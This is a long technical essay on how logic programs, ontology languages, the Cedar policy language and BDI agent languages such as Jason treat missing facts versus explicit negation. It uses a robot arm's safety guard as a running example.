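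The same paper considers a critical condition p that several sensors monitor. One sensor malfunctions, and the record then contains both `p` and `¬p`. The program no longer has a stable model (answer set), so somebody has to investigate. With absence guards alone, the record would contain no contradiction, because a sensor that finds no hazard adds no fact. Once a technician has repaired the sensor that reported `p`, the update `not p` should restore a usable program. Slota and colleagues found that it did not under Leite's earlier method, and they designed a semantics under which it does.

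Definitions differ on what the contradiction produces, so a controller has to handle it explicitly. Under the definition that Slota and colleagues use, there is no model. Under the definition in Gelfond's (1994) *Logic programming and reasoning with incomplete information*, a contradictory set of beliefs contains every literal. That set includes both `cross` and `¬cross`, so a bus that checked only for `cross` would find it.

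### Closing a predicate when the record says "or"

The rule `¬p :- not p` causes trouble when the record contains alternatives. In Gelfond's example, a suspect who is both violent and a psychopath is extremely dangerous, and a suspect who lacks either trait is not. The police record is supposed to be complete for both traits, so the program applies the rule to `violent` and `psychopath`. If the record lists John only as violent, the program concludes that he is not a psychopath and so not extremely dangerous.

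Suppose the only information about Sam in the record is that he is violent or a psychopath. The program then has two answer sets. In one, Sam is violent, and the closing rule adds that he isn't a psychopath because nothing in the set makes him one. In the other, he is a psychopath, and the closing rule adds that he isn't violent. Sam lacks one of the traits in each set, so both contain "Sam is not dangerous", and that is the program's conclusion. But the record leaves open that he has both traits, and Gelfond calls the conclusion "overly optimistic".

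A warning lamp could cause the same mistake in the work cell. Suppose the lamp lights if the gate is open or the arm has power, and there is danger when both are true. A program with both predicates closed would conclude from "gate open or power on" that there is no danger.

The error comes from evaluating `not psychopath(sam)` inside one answer set at a time, without regard to the other set, in which Sam is a psychopath. Gelfond's *epistemic specifications* add two operators that look across all the answer sets together. K F means that F holds in every one of them, and M F means that it holds in at least one. He restates the closed-world assumption as:

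`¬P(x) :- ¬M P(x).`

In words, P is false of x if no answer set contains P(x). Sam is violent in one answer set and a psychopath in another, so the rule no longer forces either trait to be false. It is then unknown whether Sam is dangerous.

The operator K repairs rules of the "listen" type. Gelfond describes a college that interviews an applicant when its rules do not settle whether the applicant is eligible for a scholarship. High grades are enough for eligibility, but fair grades are enough only for members of a minority. All the college knows about Mike is that his grades are fair or high. In the answer set with high grades, he is eligible and gets no interview. In the one with fair grades, he gets an interview. The query "interview Mike?" therefore returns "unknown", even though the college cannot determine whether he is eligible. If the rule instead requires that neither eligibility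 nor ineligibility is known (¬K for each), both answer sets contain the interview. If a bus's program recorded only that a train was on the north or the south track, its rule would need the same correction to make the bus listen at both.

For databases without negation, Gelfond proved that his restated rule gives the same answers to simple queries as Minker's generalized closed-world assumption. Both therefore treat a cell with no person on record as empty. To fix this, Gelfond removes the closed-world assumption from the semantics and lets programmers state it where they want it. This protects the arm from the error only if they don't apply the closed-world assumption to `person`.

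### "I do not believe it" or "it is false"

Gelfond and Lifschitz read `not p` as "p is not known". On this reading, a program describes a reasoner's beliefs, and each answer set is a set of beliefs the reasoner might hold. The other tradition, which runs from Clark to the well-founded semantics, treats a program as a set of definitions. A definition of "occupied" determines whether each place is occupied, so `not p` means that p is false.

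Denecker, Truszczynski and Vennekens defend the second reading in their 2017 paper and illustrate the difference with the one-rule program `P :- not Q`, whose only model is {P} under either reading. In one example, an earthquake has separated a man from his family, and he has had no news of them. Q means that his family is safe, and P means that he is unhappy. Read as beliefs, the program correctly describes a man who is unhappy because he does not know that his family is safe. Read as a definition, it wrongly implies that they are not safe. In another example, Q means that Lincoln is alive, and P means that he is dead. Here the definition reading is right, and the belief reading is wrong because it allows Lincoln to be both alive and dead.

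The arm's rule, `run(arm) :- not person(cell)`, has the same form. If `not` means "is false", the program rules out the arm running while somebody is inside the cell, but if it means "I do not believe", that can happen. The program's output is the same on either reading, so an engineer who assumes the first will think the program guarantees an empty cell whenever the arm runs, which it does not under the second.

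Denecker and colleagues accept that both readings make sense, but they think the definitional one has wider use, because definitions are common in mathematics and science and have a precise, objective meaning, whereas statements about one's own knowledge are hard to understand and open to many interpretations. The earlier paper with Lierler adds that programmers mostly use answer set programming for search problems, such as colouring a graph. Under the knowledge reading, a constraint that every node must have a colour would become "there is no x such that it is believed that x is a node and not believed that x is coloured", which is far from what the programmer meant.

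These arguments are persuasive for graphs, where the program contains every node. They don't apply to predicates that depend on sensors, because the definitional reading assumes complete knowledge, which a camera cannot guarantee. Denecker, Truszczynski and Vennekens themselves treat the scholarship interview as a case that needs the belief reading, since the decision depends on what the school knows. Permission to run an arm likewise depends on the information the controller has. On that reading, the absence guard means "run if you do not know of anybody in the cell", and few safety engineers would approve it if it were worded that way.

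### Explaining a permission

After an accident, an investigator will want to know why the controller let the arm run. Some methods of explanation trace only the facts and rules that support a conclusion, and give no reason for a condition with `not`. Similarly, in the *arguments* that Schweimeier and Schroeder define, every condition without `not` needs a supporting rule, while a condition with `not` is an assumption that stands until another argument refutes it. Schweimeier and Schroeder use arguments to work out which conclusions follow, not to write accident reports. But an explanation of this form for the bus would consist of the single rule `cross :- not train`, and would give an investigator no information about trains.

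s(CASP), the system that Arias and colleagues use, does give reasons for negative conditions. From Clark's completion it builds *dual rules*, which state when each predicate fails. For the cell program they amount to:

`not person(Z) :- not camera(Z), not mat(Z).`
`not camera(Z) :- Z ≠ left.`
`not mat(Z).`

The system can print a tree of the rules it used. For the right-hand arm, the tree would show that `not person(right)` follows from `not camera(right)`, which holds because right is not left, and `not mat(right)`, which holds unconditionally. An attentive reader would see from the last entry that the mats contributed no facts, but the tree cannot show whether anybody had plugged them in.

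Dual rules also avoid the error that made Prolog miss occupied zones. For the query `not camera(Z)`, s(CASP) returns any Z other than `left`.

If the arm's rule were `run(Z) :- ¬person(Z)`, even a method that traces only positive support would have to include the fact or rule behind `¬person(right)`. An investigator could then ask which device supplied that fact or rule, and when.

### Who records that there is no train?

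One objection to strong negation is that it only moves the problem, since whoever or whatever records `¬train` can be wrong. The vision program in the work cell might well output `¬person` whenever its detector finds nobody, even when the lens is dirty. The closed-world assumption would then have moved from the arm's rules into the camera software.

The objection is correct about false clearances, and no choice of logic removes them. But under `cross :- ¬train`, as under any clearance guard, a source that stops reporting produces no new permission. The guard also moves the problem from the rule's author, who usually doesn't know what the sensor can detect, to the sensor's designer, who does and can therefore solve it.

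Railway track circuits have long worked this way. A battery sends a weak current along the rails of a section to a relay at the far end, and the signal shows clear only while the current arrives. A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the current, which turns the signal red. A broken wire or a dead battery also turns it red. The system therefore needs continuous evidence that the section is empty, and most faults interrupt that evidence. However, rust or crushed leaves on the rails can insulate the wheels of a light train, and the section then reads as clear while the train is on it.

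## From 1994: open-world languages and records declared complete in part

With strong negation, a program can treat a missing `train` fact as unknown, but then something has to record `¬train` before the bus may cross. Recording negatives one at a time is impractical when an agent needs many. In 1994 Keith Golden, Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld described an agent that gets many negatives from a single statement that its list of some kind of thing is complete. Their method lies between the closed-world assumption and the open-world languages, in which a missing entry alone proves nothing.

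### "Unknown" is not an instruction

The best-known open-world language is OWL, the Web Ontology Language, a standard for describing classes of things and the relations between them in what is called an *ontology*. *SHACL validation in the presence of ontologies* (Oudshoorn, Ortiz and Šimkus, 2025) explains that OWL treats recorded facts as true but allows other facts to be true if they are consistent with the record. A statement follows only if it holds in every model of both the facts and the ontology.

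Suppose somebody asks whether a person is in the cell, and the record is empty. Some models have a person in the cell and others do not, so neither the statement nor its negation follows. General knowledge such as "every technician is a person" does not help, because no technician is on record either. A "no" follows only if the record contains something incompatible with a person being there, such as a statement that the cell belongs to a class `EmptyZone` and a rule that empty zones contain nobody.

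*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) points out that a record holding only positive facts can never establish that something is false. In its example, the record lists Marie Curie as a citizen of Poland, but whether she was also an Australian citizen is unknown because that citizenship may be missing from the record. Similarly, if a camera reports only the people it detects, a robot arm that waits for proof that nobody is present will never move.

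An OWL reasoner works out what follows from the record, and the designer still has to decide what the arm does with the result. Reasoners usually check whether one particular statement follows, which gives a yes or a no. A controller might then contain this code:

`if follows(person(cell)): stop`
`else: run`

The `else` branch covers both "nobody is there" and "unknown", so the controller has an absence guard again, even though its reasoner never made the closed-world assumption. To distinguish these cases, the controller has to check both whether `person(cell)` follows and whether its negation follows. It needs a third branch for when neither follows, like the bus's `listen` rule. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026), a set of test questions for language models, uses a third branch of this kind. When a software service's approval is unknown, the correct action is to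 request more information. That is a sensible design choice, but it does not follow from the logic.

### Knowing that a list is complete

In *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994) describe XII, a planner they built for a "softbot", a program that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a UNIX computer. XII could not treat its record of the machine's files as complete. It also could not store a negative fact for every absent file, because infinitely many possible file names are missing from any directory. But the command `ls -a` lists all the files in a directory, so after running it, XII could rule out any others in that directory.

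XII has two databases. One contains facts, each marked true or false. The other contains statements of *local closed-world information*, written LCW(Φ), where Φ is a pattern such as "file f is in directory /tex". LCW(Φ) means that every true instance of the pattern is in the first database. To look up a particular statement, XII goes through three steps:

1. If the statement is in the database of facts, XII returns its recorded value, true or false.
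2. If it is missing but a closure statement covers it, XII returns false.
3. Otherwise, XII returns unknown.

The second step is an ordinary valid inference. If the statement were true, the database would contain it, and the database does not, so the statement is false. As Golden and colleagues stress, the agent has not assumed a closed world here, because it carried out an action that gave it complete information about one directory.

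The main purpose of closure was to avoid wasted work. Without it, the softbot kept looking for things it had already ruled out, and a typical file search included 16 unnecessary `ls` commands. On 22 problems, 13 of them solvable, the softbot executed 724 steps without closure and 55 with it. Without closure, it also failed to finish eight of the problems within 100 seconds of processor time. An arm that takes another image whenever the answer is unknown needs a similar way to decide when to stop looking.

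### How an agent loses closure

XII has to keep track of when a closure statement stops being true. Golden and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. In *information loss*, an action makes a known fact unknown. If XII has the length of every file in a directory and then compresses one, it no longer has them all. In *domain growth*, something new enters the set, such as a file of unknown length moved into the directory. XII can restore closure by measuring the new file. Moving a file out doesn't break closure, because XII still has the lengths of the remaining files. Golden, Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *Tractable Closed World Reasoning with Updates*, give rules for keeping closure statements up to date without excessive computation.

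The same distinction applies if the cell's record lists people individually. The list of those still inside remains complete when somebody leaves, but somebody may have come in when the gate opens, so the controller should then withdraw the closure statement until it has scanned the cell again.

But an agent can withdraw closure only in response to changes it learns of. Golden and colleagues assume that no hidden outside event invalidates the planner's information. That is reasonable for a directory that nobody else uses, but a person slipping through the gate is such an event. In a footnote, they mention that the softbot addresses this by giving both its facts and its closure statements expiry times. This is probably the most important part of the method for a robot arm, because closure statements then lapse even if no message arrives to withdraw them.

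*Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* points out that the closure language also has a gap, because LCW statements cannot express exceptions such as "I know every case except this one". An update therefore sometimes discards information the agent has. If a camera could see everything in the cell except one cabinet, LCW statements could not declare the cell complete except for that cabinet. The arm would then stand still more than necessary. This is the safer error, and the designer could reduce it by dividing the cell into smaller zones.

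### Three scans of the cell

Suppose `scanned(Z, T)` records that a scan covered the whole of zone Z at time T, and `recent(T)` holds until that scan is too old. The arm's rules could then be:

`complete(Z) :- scanned(Z, T), recent(T).`
`¬person(Z) :- complete(Z), not person(Z).`
`run(arm) :- ¬person(left), ¬person(right).`

The middle line is the rule that closes a single predicate, with the added condition that the record for the zone must be complete. In the following table, the controller asks whether anybody is in the cell:

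| Latest scan | Complete for | Person in the cell? | The arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| full, recent, found nobody | both halves | no | runs |
| full, recent, found a person | both halves | yes | stands still |
| left half only, found nobody | left half | unknown | stands still |
| left half only, found a person | left half | yes | stands still |
| full, found nobody, now too old | neither half | unknown | stands still |

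After a full scan that found nobody, `complete` holds for both halves and `not person` succeeds for both, so the arm may run. If a pallet hides part of the right half, the scanner records only `scanned(left, T)`. The controller can still conclude `¬person(left)`, but it can conclude nothing about the right half, so it should scan there next. A partial scan can still show that someone is in the cell, because detecting one person is enough.

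An outdated scan differs from a recent one only in its time stamp. Suppose the gate is 2 metres from the arm, and somebody walks in at 1.6 metres per second just after the scan and reaches the arm in 1.25 seconds. If the arm needs 0.4 seconds to stop, its permission must end no later than 0.85 seconds after the scan. That time must be counted from when the scanner captured the image, not from when the software finished processing it, or slow processing would make old scans look recent.

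These rules still contain `not person(Z)`, so losing a `person` fact can add a permission, while losing a `scanned` fact can only remove one. If the scanner sends its coverage report separately from its list of detected people, the list may get lost while the report arrives, and the arm then runs with somebody inside. Sending both in one message avoids this, because if the message is lost, the claim of completeness is lost along with the detections.

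### Completeness statements beyond robots

*Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*, by Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas, argues that most realistic applications in robotics need an open world, and offers a faster way to reason about the parts an agent can close. Heflin (2002) wrote to the group designing a web ontology language that a document could declare itself complete for some class of things, as American Airlines' website is for American Airlines flights. *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of a Theory for Locally Closed Databases*, by Denecker, Cortés-Calabuig and colleagues, studies databases that are accurate but incomplete, and adds statements about where they are complete.

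Razniewski and colleagues define completeness by comparing the actual record with an ideal one that contains every true statement in its field. The actual record is complete for a pattern if the two contain the same matching entries. For example, if the list of Marie Curie's advisees is complete and Louis de Broglie is not on it, one may conclude that she did not advise him. According to Belardinelli and colleagues, earlier work by Darari and others also set out when a knowledge base is complete enough for such negative conclusions.

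Supplying these declarations for millions of entries takes a lot of work. A common shortcut, the *partial completeness assumption*, is to assume that if the record gives at least one value for a property, it gives all of them. Under this assumption, if the record lists one award for Curie, we conclude that she won no others, but if it lists no pets, she may or may not have had some. Razniewski and colleagues report that the assumption often holds in large knowledge bases. In the cell it would be dangerous. A record that the left half is occupied would count as a complete list of occupied halves, so detecting a person on the left would permit the arm to move on the right.

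### Open-world rules with a closed-world check

Many organisations want both kinds of reasoning on the same data. OWL derives facts missing from the data, while SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, treats the data as complete and checks whether they satisfy stated constraints, called shapes. Oudshoorn and colleagues show how combining the two can go wrong. Suppose a shape requires that a pet owner have a pet and that none of the owner's pets be dangerous. John has a hamster. Under the usual open-world reading, John fails the check even if the ontology declares hamsters harmless, because he might have another pet that is dangerous.

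They add to the data only what the ontology forces, then check the shape as if the result were complete. This would catch one of the mistakes that can start the robot arm. If the vision program records `human(cell)` and the ontology declares every human a person, `person(cell)` follows, and a shape that forbids people in the cell fails. But if the vision program records nothing, the ontology adds nothing, and the same shape passes. To keep the arm from starting when the record is missing, a designer would need a shape that requires a recent full scan. SHACL's closed-world reading then helps safety, because a missing scan makes the check fail.

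How the two languages are combined can also affect how many people the check allows for. In another example, the ontology requires every pet owner to have a pet, and the record already lists Ace as John's. An earlier method would add a second, unnamed pet, which might not be a hamster, so the shape "all John's pets are hamsters" would fail. Oudshoorn and colleagues add no second pet, because Ace already satisfies the requirement. Their method is sensible for checking data, but if a controller applied it to a cell with one recorded person, the lack of a second person in the result would not be evidence that the first is alone.

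Combining an ontology with SHACL constraints can make validation slow. Oudshoorn and colleagues prove that, even for very simple ontologies, the worst-case time grows exponentially with the combined size of the ontology, constraints and data, but only polynomially when just the data grow. *Rewrite Once, Validate Anywhere* (2026) presents SHAcOWL, a tool that limits what the ontology can express and rewrites the constraints in advance so that ordinary SHACL validators can check them. In the paper's experiments, validation took about as long as it did on data to which a reasoner had already added the derived facts.

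### A checker that rejects careless reads

Cedar, an Amazon Web Services language for deciding who may do what in an application, has an automatic check for missing information. Its policies either permit or forbid an action. A request succeeds only if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024). If no policy applies, Cedar denies the request, which looks like the cautious default.

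Trouble comes from policies that read an attribute the data do not contain. Reading a missing attribute causes an error, and, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains, Cedar then ignores the whole policy. For a permit policy this is harmless, because it can only take permission away. Ignoring a forbid policy can grant permission. One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) gives an example in which anybody may connect to a system's endpoints, but a second policy forbids connections to the administrators' endpoint unless this condition holds:

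`context.viaAdminNetwork == true`

When a connection comes from elsewhere, the application omits the attribute instead of setting it to false. The forbid policy therefore fails with an error on exactly the connections it should block, and Cedar lets them through. Cedar's error handling makes a policy written as a clearance guard act as an absence guard.

Cedar's designers considered denying every request for which any policy produces an error. They decided against it because, according to Cedar's documentation, an application that works well with 100 policies might suddenly deny everything because of an error in the 101st. An application can still inspect the reported errors and deny the request itself. The designers' choice is defensible for a web service. But while stopping a robot arm because of a faulty rule costs money, ignoring a faulty prohibition may injure somebody, so the arm's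 designer should deny any request for which a policy produces an error.

Cedar's *validator* can catch the mistake before anyone uses the policy. The developer writes a schema that lists the attributes and marks those that may be missing as optional. The validator then rejects any policy that reads an optional attribute without first checking that it is present. The corrected condition is:

`context has "viaAdminNetwork" && context.viaAdminNetwork == true`

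If the attribute is missing, the part before `&&` is false, so Cedar skips the rest and the forbid policy applies. To enforce this, the validator tracks which attributes are certain to be present at each point in the condition. A `has` check makes its attribute certain in the part that Cedar evaluates only when the check succeeds. The validator reports an error if the condition reads an optional attribute where its presence is not certain.

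However, the validator does not decide what a missing attribute should mean. Both of these conditions pass, assuming a separate policy permits the arm to run:

`forbid … unless { context has clear && context.clear }`
`forbid … when { context has person && context.person }`

If the camera sends nothing, the first stops the arm and the second lets it run. The validator requires the author to state what happens when the attribute is missing, so a reviewer can see which of the two the author chose.

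### When the declaration is false

Every method here that draws a negative conclusion from a missing entry relies on somebody's claim that part of the record is complete. If the claim is false, the arm makes the same mistake as under Reiter's assumption. Cedar's schema is such a claim. Cedar's documentation calls it a contract between the application and its policies, and gives the example of a schema in which every employee has a `name`. If the application sends `firstName` instead, a policy that passed validation fails when it reads `name`, and Cedar ignores that policy. By default, Cedar leaves it to the application to check its data against the schema at run time.

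A program that infers completeness from patterns in the record can make errors that are harder to notice. Razniewski and colleagues describe several such patterns, including that a list unchanged over recent editions is probably complete. By combining patterns, researchers could predict completeness well for nine of the ten properties they tested, all except spouses. This is useful for biographies, but in the cell a frozen camera produces a list that never changes, so a program using the same pattern would mark the record complete just when the camera had failed.

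False declarations are a serious objection to local closure, but they don't make it equivalent to closing the whole record, because each declaration covers a particular place and time and other evidence can contradict it. Razniewski and colleagues show how a count can provide that evidence. If Curie won 37 awards and the record lists only two, about 5 per cent, the record cannot be complete. The light barrier at the gate can provide a similar count for the cell. If it has counted two people in and nobody out, and a supposedly full scan lists only one, the controller should withdraw `complete` for both halves and keep the arm still until somebody has found the other person. If the barrier and the scan agree, that is weaker evidence that the scan is complete, since both sensors can miss the same person.

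## From 1996: how agent languages test for a missing belief

Strong negation and completeness statements protect the arm only if its programming language can test for them. AgentSpeak(L), which Anand Rao introduced in 1996, brought Prolog's style to BDI agents, including Prolog's treatment of missing facts, and had only one kind of "not". Its best-known descendant, Jason, added strong negation, but by default it also deletes a recorded hazard as soon as the sensors stop reporting it.

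### How an agent picks a plan

An AgentSpeak plan has three parts:

`triggering_event : context <- body.`

The triggering event is a change in the agent's beliefs or goals, such as a new belief `+person(cell)`, a lost belief `-person(cell)` or a new goal `+!run`. The context is the plan's guard, and the body lists the steps to carry out. Bordini and Hübner (2007), in *Jason*, the manual for their interpreter of that name, give the example of an agent that wants concert tickets and phones the venue if the phone is not busy:

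`+!book_tickets(A,V) : not busy(phone) <- call(V); ...`

Under Rao's definition, a plan is *relevant* if its triggering event matches what has happened, and *applicable* if its guard also follows from the agent's beliefs. In symbols, a relevant plan with the guard b₁ ∧ … ∧ bₘ is applicable when

B ⊨ (b₁ ∧ … ∧ bₘ)σθ

Here B is the belief base, σ fills in the variables that the event fixes, such as the artist and the venue, and θ fills in any that remain.

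An AgentSpeak(L) agent starts with a list of atoms without negation, so under classical logic this definition would never let the agent call the venue. The plan works only if "follows" includes the closed-world assumption.

Jason runs an agent by repeating a cycle in which it reads the percepts, updates the belief base, takes one event from a queue, finds the relevant plans and checks their guards. If several plans are applicable, it chooses the first by default. Then it carries out one step of one plan in progress.

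Jason checks the guard only when it chooses the plan, so the conditions that permitted a plan can change while a long body is still running. Suppose the body is `release(brake); swing(arm)`. The two steps run in different cycles, and steps from other plans may run in between. If somebody walks in after the brake is released, `person(cell)` enters the belief base, but the arm still swings unless another plan reacts to that event in time. A programmer can narrow the gap by putting the test goal `?~person(cell)` just before `swing(arm)`, which makes the plan fail if the belief base no longer contains a clearance. Jason also has an `atomic` label that keeps the agent's other plans from running in between. Either way, a gap of about one cycle remains, so the arm still needs a way to stop mid-swing.

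### The cell in Jason

In Jason, `~` stands for strong negation and may precede an atom in a belief, a percept, a guard or a triggering event. An agent whose programmer never uses it works under the closed-world assumption, as Bordini and Hübner point out. With both negations available, the cell's rule can take these forms:

`+!run : not person(cell) <- swing(arm).`

`+!run : ~person(cell) <- swing(arm).`

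`+!run : not person(cell) & not ~person(cell) <- scan(cell); !run.`

The plan with `not person(cell)` has an absence guard, and the plan with `~person(cell)` has a clearance guard. The scanning plan applies when the agent has no belief either way. It takes a new image and tries again.

The results of the four basic tests depend on what the belief base contains:

| Belief base | `person` | `~person` | `not person` | `not ~person` |
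|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| `person` | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| `~person` | fails | passes | passes | fails |
| both | passes | passes | fails | fails |

According to its FAQ, Jason does not strictly use a three-valued logic. It looks up `person` and `~person` separately, and "unknown" means that it found neither.

To make an existing controller safer, a programmer has to put the scanning plan above the plan with the absence guard or, better, replace the absence guard with a clearance guard and the scanning plan. Adding the scanning plan below would change nothing, because whenever it is applicable, so is the plan above it, and Jason takes the first applicable plan.

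*Programming Multi-Agent Systems in AgentSpeak Using Jason* (Bordini, Hübner and Wooldridge, 2007) gives a household version of the scanning plan. An agent that is about to leave home and believes neither `raining` nor `~raining` opens the curtains or asks its mother. Asking has an advantage for the arm too, because a missing percept generates no error, whereas if another agent fails to answer a question by a deadline, Jason generates a failure event labelled `ask_failed`, to which a plan can respond.

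The same slides show how easily the two negations can be swapped, in two versions of a plan for a rover that goes to examine a rock with a green patch. The AgentSpeak version has the guard `not battery_charge(low)`, while the Jason version has `~battery_charge(low)` and a condition about the rover's goals. If the battery gauge fails and reports nothing, the AgentSpeak rover sets off but the Jason rover stays where it is. Students may well miss the difference, because Williams first tells them to read `~` as "not" and only later separates the two in the lecture, *AgentSpeak and Jason*, at the University of Liverpool.

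Jason's belief base can also contain rules with strongly negated conclusions, so the closing rule `~person(cell) :- not person(cell)` can undo a clearance guard here, as it did for the bus.

### The person behind the pallet

In each cycle, Jason's *belief update function* compares the new percepts with the belief base. Williams, in *The Jason Interpreter*, states the default as two rules, where P is the list of percepts and B is the belief base:

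1. Add each literal that is in P but not in B.
2. Remove each literal that is in B but no longer in P.

In practice, the second rule erases only beliefs that came from perception, which Jason labels `source(percept)`, although read literally it would also erase what the agent had noted for itself or heard from others. Bordini and Hübner's example of a robot that collects rubbish on Mars depends on this restriction. The robot notes where it stopped searching, carries the rubbish to an incinerator and uses the note to find its way back.

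The default treats each list of percepts as complete, so a person who drops off the list drops out of the agent's beliefs. Suppose a camera reports `person(cell)` when it sees somebody, and `~person(cell)` only when it can see the whole cell and finds it empty. A worker then steps behind a pallet:

| Cycle | In the cell | Percepts | Belief base | `not person(cell)` | `~person(cell)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
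| 1 | worker in view | `person(cell)` | `person(cell)` | fails | fails |
| 2 | worker behind the pallet | none | empty | passes | fails |
| 3 | worker in view again | `person(cell)` | `person(cell)` | fails | fails |

The absence guard permits the arm to run in cycle 2, although the agent held a belief about the worker one cycle earlier and has received no evidence that anyone left. The clearance guard keeps the arm still throughout.

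The deletion also generates the event `-person(cell)`. A programmer might use it to restart work when the worker has gone:

`-person(cell) <- !run.`

But the event is the same whether the worker has left through the gate or gone behind the pallet. If the goal `run` has an absence guard, this plan starts the arm just after the camera stops detecting someone.

Deletion makes a clearance guard safer. When the camera stops reporting `~person(cell)`, Jason removes it from the belief base and the arm loses its permission. A broken camera has this effect only if the Java code that passes percepts to the agent also removes the old percept. In the environment class that Bordini and Hübner describe, a percept stays on the list until the code calls `removePercept` or `clearPercepts`. If the camera software crashes just after adding `~person(cell)`, the agent may keep receiving that clearance in every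 cycle. The code should therefore clear the list when an image is overdue.

A setting called `nrcbp` can also keep old clearances in force. It sets how many reasoning cycles pass before the agent perceives its environment again. The default is 1, and the manual suggests that programmers may want a higher number when little changes around the agent. At 5 milliseconds a cycle, a setting of 200 would let the arm act on percepts one second old, but a clearance was valid for only 0.85 seconds in the earlier example of the gate 2 metres away.

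### Remembering a hazard that has gone out of sight

The agent can hold on to a sighting by making a note of its own, which the belief update does not delete:

`+person(cell) <- +inside(worker).`

`+left(worker) <- -inside(worker).`

`+!run : ~person(cell) & not inside(worker) <- swing(arm).`

Here `left(worker)` is a percept from the gate. Once the camera has detected the worker, the arm stays still until the gate reports that the worker has left, even if the camera wrongly reports an empty cell before then. With several people in the cell, the agent would need a note for each of them. The note may also come late, because Jason updates beliefs immediately but handles one event per cycle, so a `run` goal further up the queue can be handled before the plan that makes the note.

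An agent can also record that it has lost a belief. *Task goals and multi-tasking*, which concerns the robot language TeleoR, describes an agent that drops a lapsed percept from its beliefs but can store a time-stamped fact, such as `forgotten_at(open(room1,door2),T)`, to remember when it held the belief. In the cell, a `forgotten_at` fact for `person(cell)` without a matching exit at the gate would be a good reason to scan.

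Jason labels a report from another agent with the sender's name, so a guard can require particular sources. Bordini and Hübner give the example of a plan that applies only if two named witnesses both report that somebody is cheating. The arm could similarly require `~person(cell)` from two independent sensor agents. But such a report stays in the belief base after its sender stops communicating, until the sender withdraws it or a plan deletes it. Percepts lapse automatically, but they all carry the same label, which doesn't identify the sensor they came from.

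Programmers can also replace the default update. *Plan-belief Revision in Jason* (Jensen and Villadsen, 2015) describes the same deletion of lapsed percepts eight years after the manual, and programmers can still easily encounter it. When a user asked on Jason's mailing list in April 2024 how to handle percepts differently, Hübner replied that the user would have to customise the update function (Karaduman, 2024).

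An easier precaution is to test the agent with missing percepts. Jason lets a programmer override the method that collects percepts, and the manual recommends doing so to simulate faulty perception. A test could remove `person(cell)` from the collected percepts at random while somebody is in a simulated cell and count how often the arm moves.

There seems to be no published account of an accident or field failure in which a deployed agent written in Jason or a similar language acted because a hazard was missing from its beliefs. This is only mildly reassuring, because few such agents seem to control dangerous machinery and nobody keeps a complete list of their failures. An investigator might also struggle to recognise such a failure, because by default Jason prints the agent's actions and messages but not its beliefs. The output would show `swing(arm)` but not the belief deletion that came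 before it. The FAQ describes an option that would preserve that evidence by saving the agent's whole state to a file in every cycle.

### When the agent believes both

If the camera reports `~person(cell)` while a pressure mat reports `person(cell)`, Jason stores both. Bordini and Hübner warn that the default functions make every requested change, even if this creates a direct contradiction, and that the environment's programmer has to keep contradictions out of the percepts.

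The last row of the table of tests shows what follows. The absence guard fails because `person` is on record, and the arm stays still. The clearance guard passes because `~person` is on record too, and the arm swings at whoever is standing on the mat. In this one case the clearance guard is the more dangerous of the two. Combining them solves the problem:

`+!run : ~person(cell) & not person(cell) <- swing(arm).`

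This guard passes only if the agent has a clearance and no report of a person. Putting a plan for `person(cell)` above the others would also work, but only while Jason takes the first applicable plan. Programmers can replace that rule, for instance with one that picks the plan with the highest expected utility.

Jensen and Villadsen let Jason remove contradictions automatically. In their example, an agent is searching for treasure. One agent tells it that the treasure is at location a. Another says that the treasure is at neither a nor b, although the searcher's own sensors point to b. Their method records what supports each belief and, when it finds a contradiction, removes the belief with the weakest support. For measuring support, they cite a ranking that Nguyen suggested in 2009, which puts percepts highest, followed by the agent's own notes, its built-in plans and what other agents have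 told it. They add that it is hard to decide when one ranking is better than another.

Nguyen's ranking puts percepts above messages, which suits a treasure hunt, where an informant may be lying, but could be dangerous in the cell. If a separate agent at the gate reports `person(cell)` and the camera delivers `~person(cell)` as a percept, the method would discard the gate's report. The arm would then run with a belief base that looks consistent. A safety engineer would rank beliefs by what they imply for the arm and keep `person(cell)` whatever its source.

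### The same guards in GWENDOLEN and GOAL

Other agent languages distinguish "not believed" from "believed false" in different ways. Louise Dennis and colleagues designed GWENDOLEN for agents that a model checker can verify. Koen Hindriks and colleagues developed GOAL, whose agents usually store their beliefs as a Prolog program.

| Language | Absence guard | Clearance guard |
|---|---|---|
| Jason | `not person(cell)` | `~person(cell)` |
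| GWENDOLEN | `~B person(cell)` | `B clear(cell)` |
| GOAL | `not(bel(person(cell)))` | `bel(clear(cell))` |

In GWENDOLEN, `B` tests whether the agent believes something, and `~B` tests whether it does not. `~B person(cell)` therefore passes when the belief base is empty, whereas Jason's `~person(cell)` fails because it requires an explicit belief that no person is in the cell. A programmer who moves between the two languages, or a reviewer who knows only one, could easily mistake a check that no person is recorded for a check that the cell is known to be clear.

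In GOAL, the guard `bel(not(person(cell)))` gives the same result as `not(bel(person(cell)))`, even though it looks like "the agent believes that nobody is in the cell". This is because GOAL passes the expression inside `bel` to Prolog, whose `not` is negation as failure. A GOAL programmer who wants a clearance guard needs a separate positive fact such as `clear(cell)`.

In GOAL, the programmer also writes the rules that insert and delete beliefs as percepts change. An agent may still delete its belief about the worker behind the pallet, but a reviewer can find the rule responsible in the program, whereas in Jason the deletion happens inside the interpreter.

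### Possible worlds in Jason

With a clearance guard, some device has to record each negative fact that the arm needs, but an agent can sometimes infer one from other evidence. For example, if the only worker in the building is on the left side of the cell, nobody is on the right. *Epistemic Reasoning in Jason* (Vezina and Esfandiari, 2022) extends Jason to draw such conclusions from a list of possible situations, or *worlds*.

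The programmer first lists the possible values of each unknown. For the single worker, the rule could be:

`range(where(X)) :- .member(X, [left, right, outside]).`

This produces three worlds, one for each place. Further rules can link unknowns, for example by stating what the sensors should detect from each position. When the agent gains a belief, the extension discards every world that conflicts with it. The query `where(right)` then succeeds only if the worker is on the right in every remaining world, `~where(right)` only if the worker is on the right in none, and `possible(where(right))` if the worker is there in at least one.

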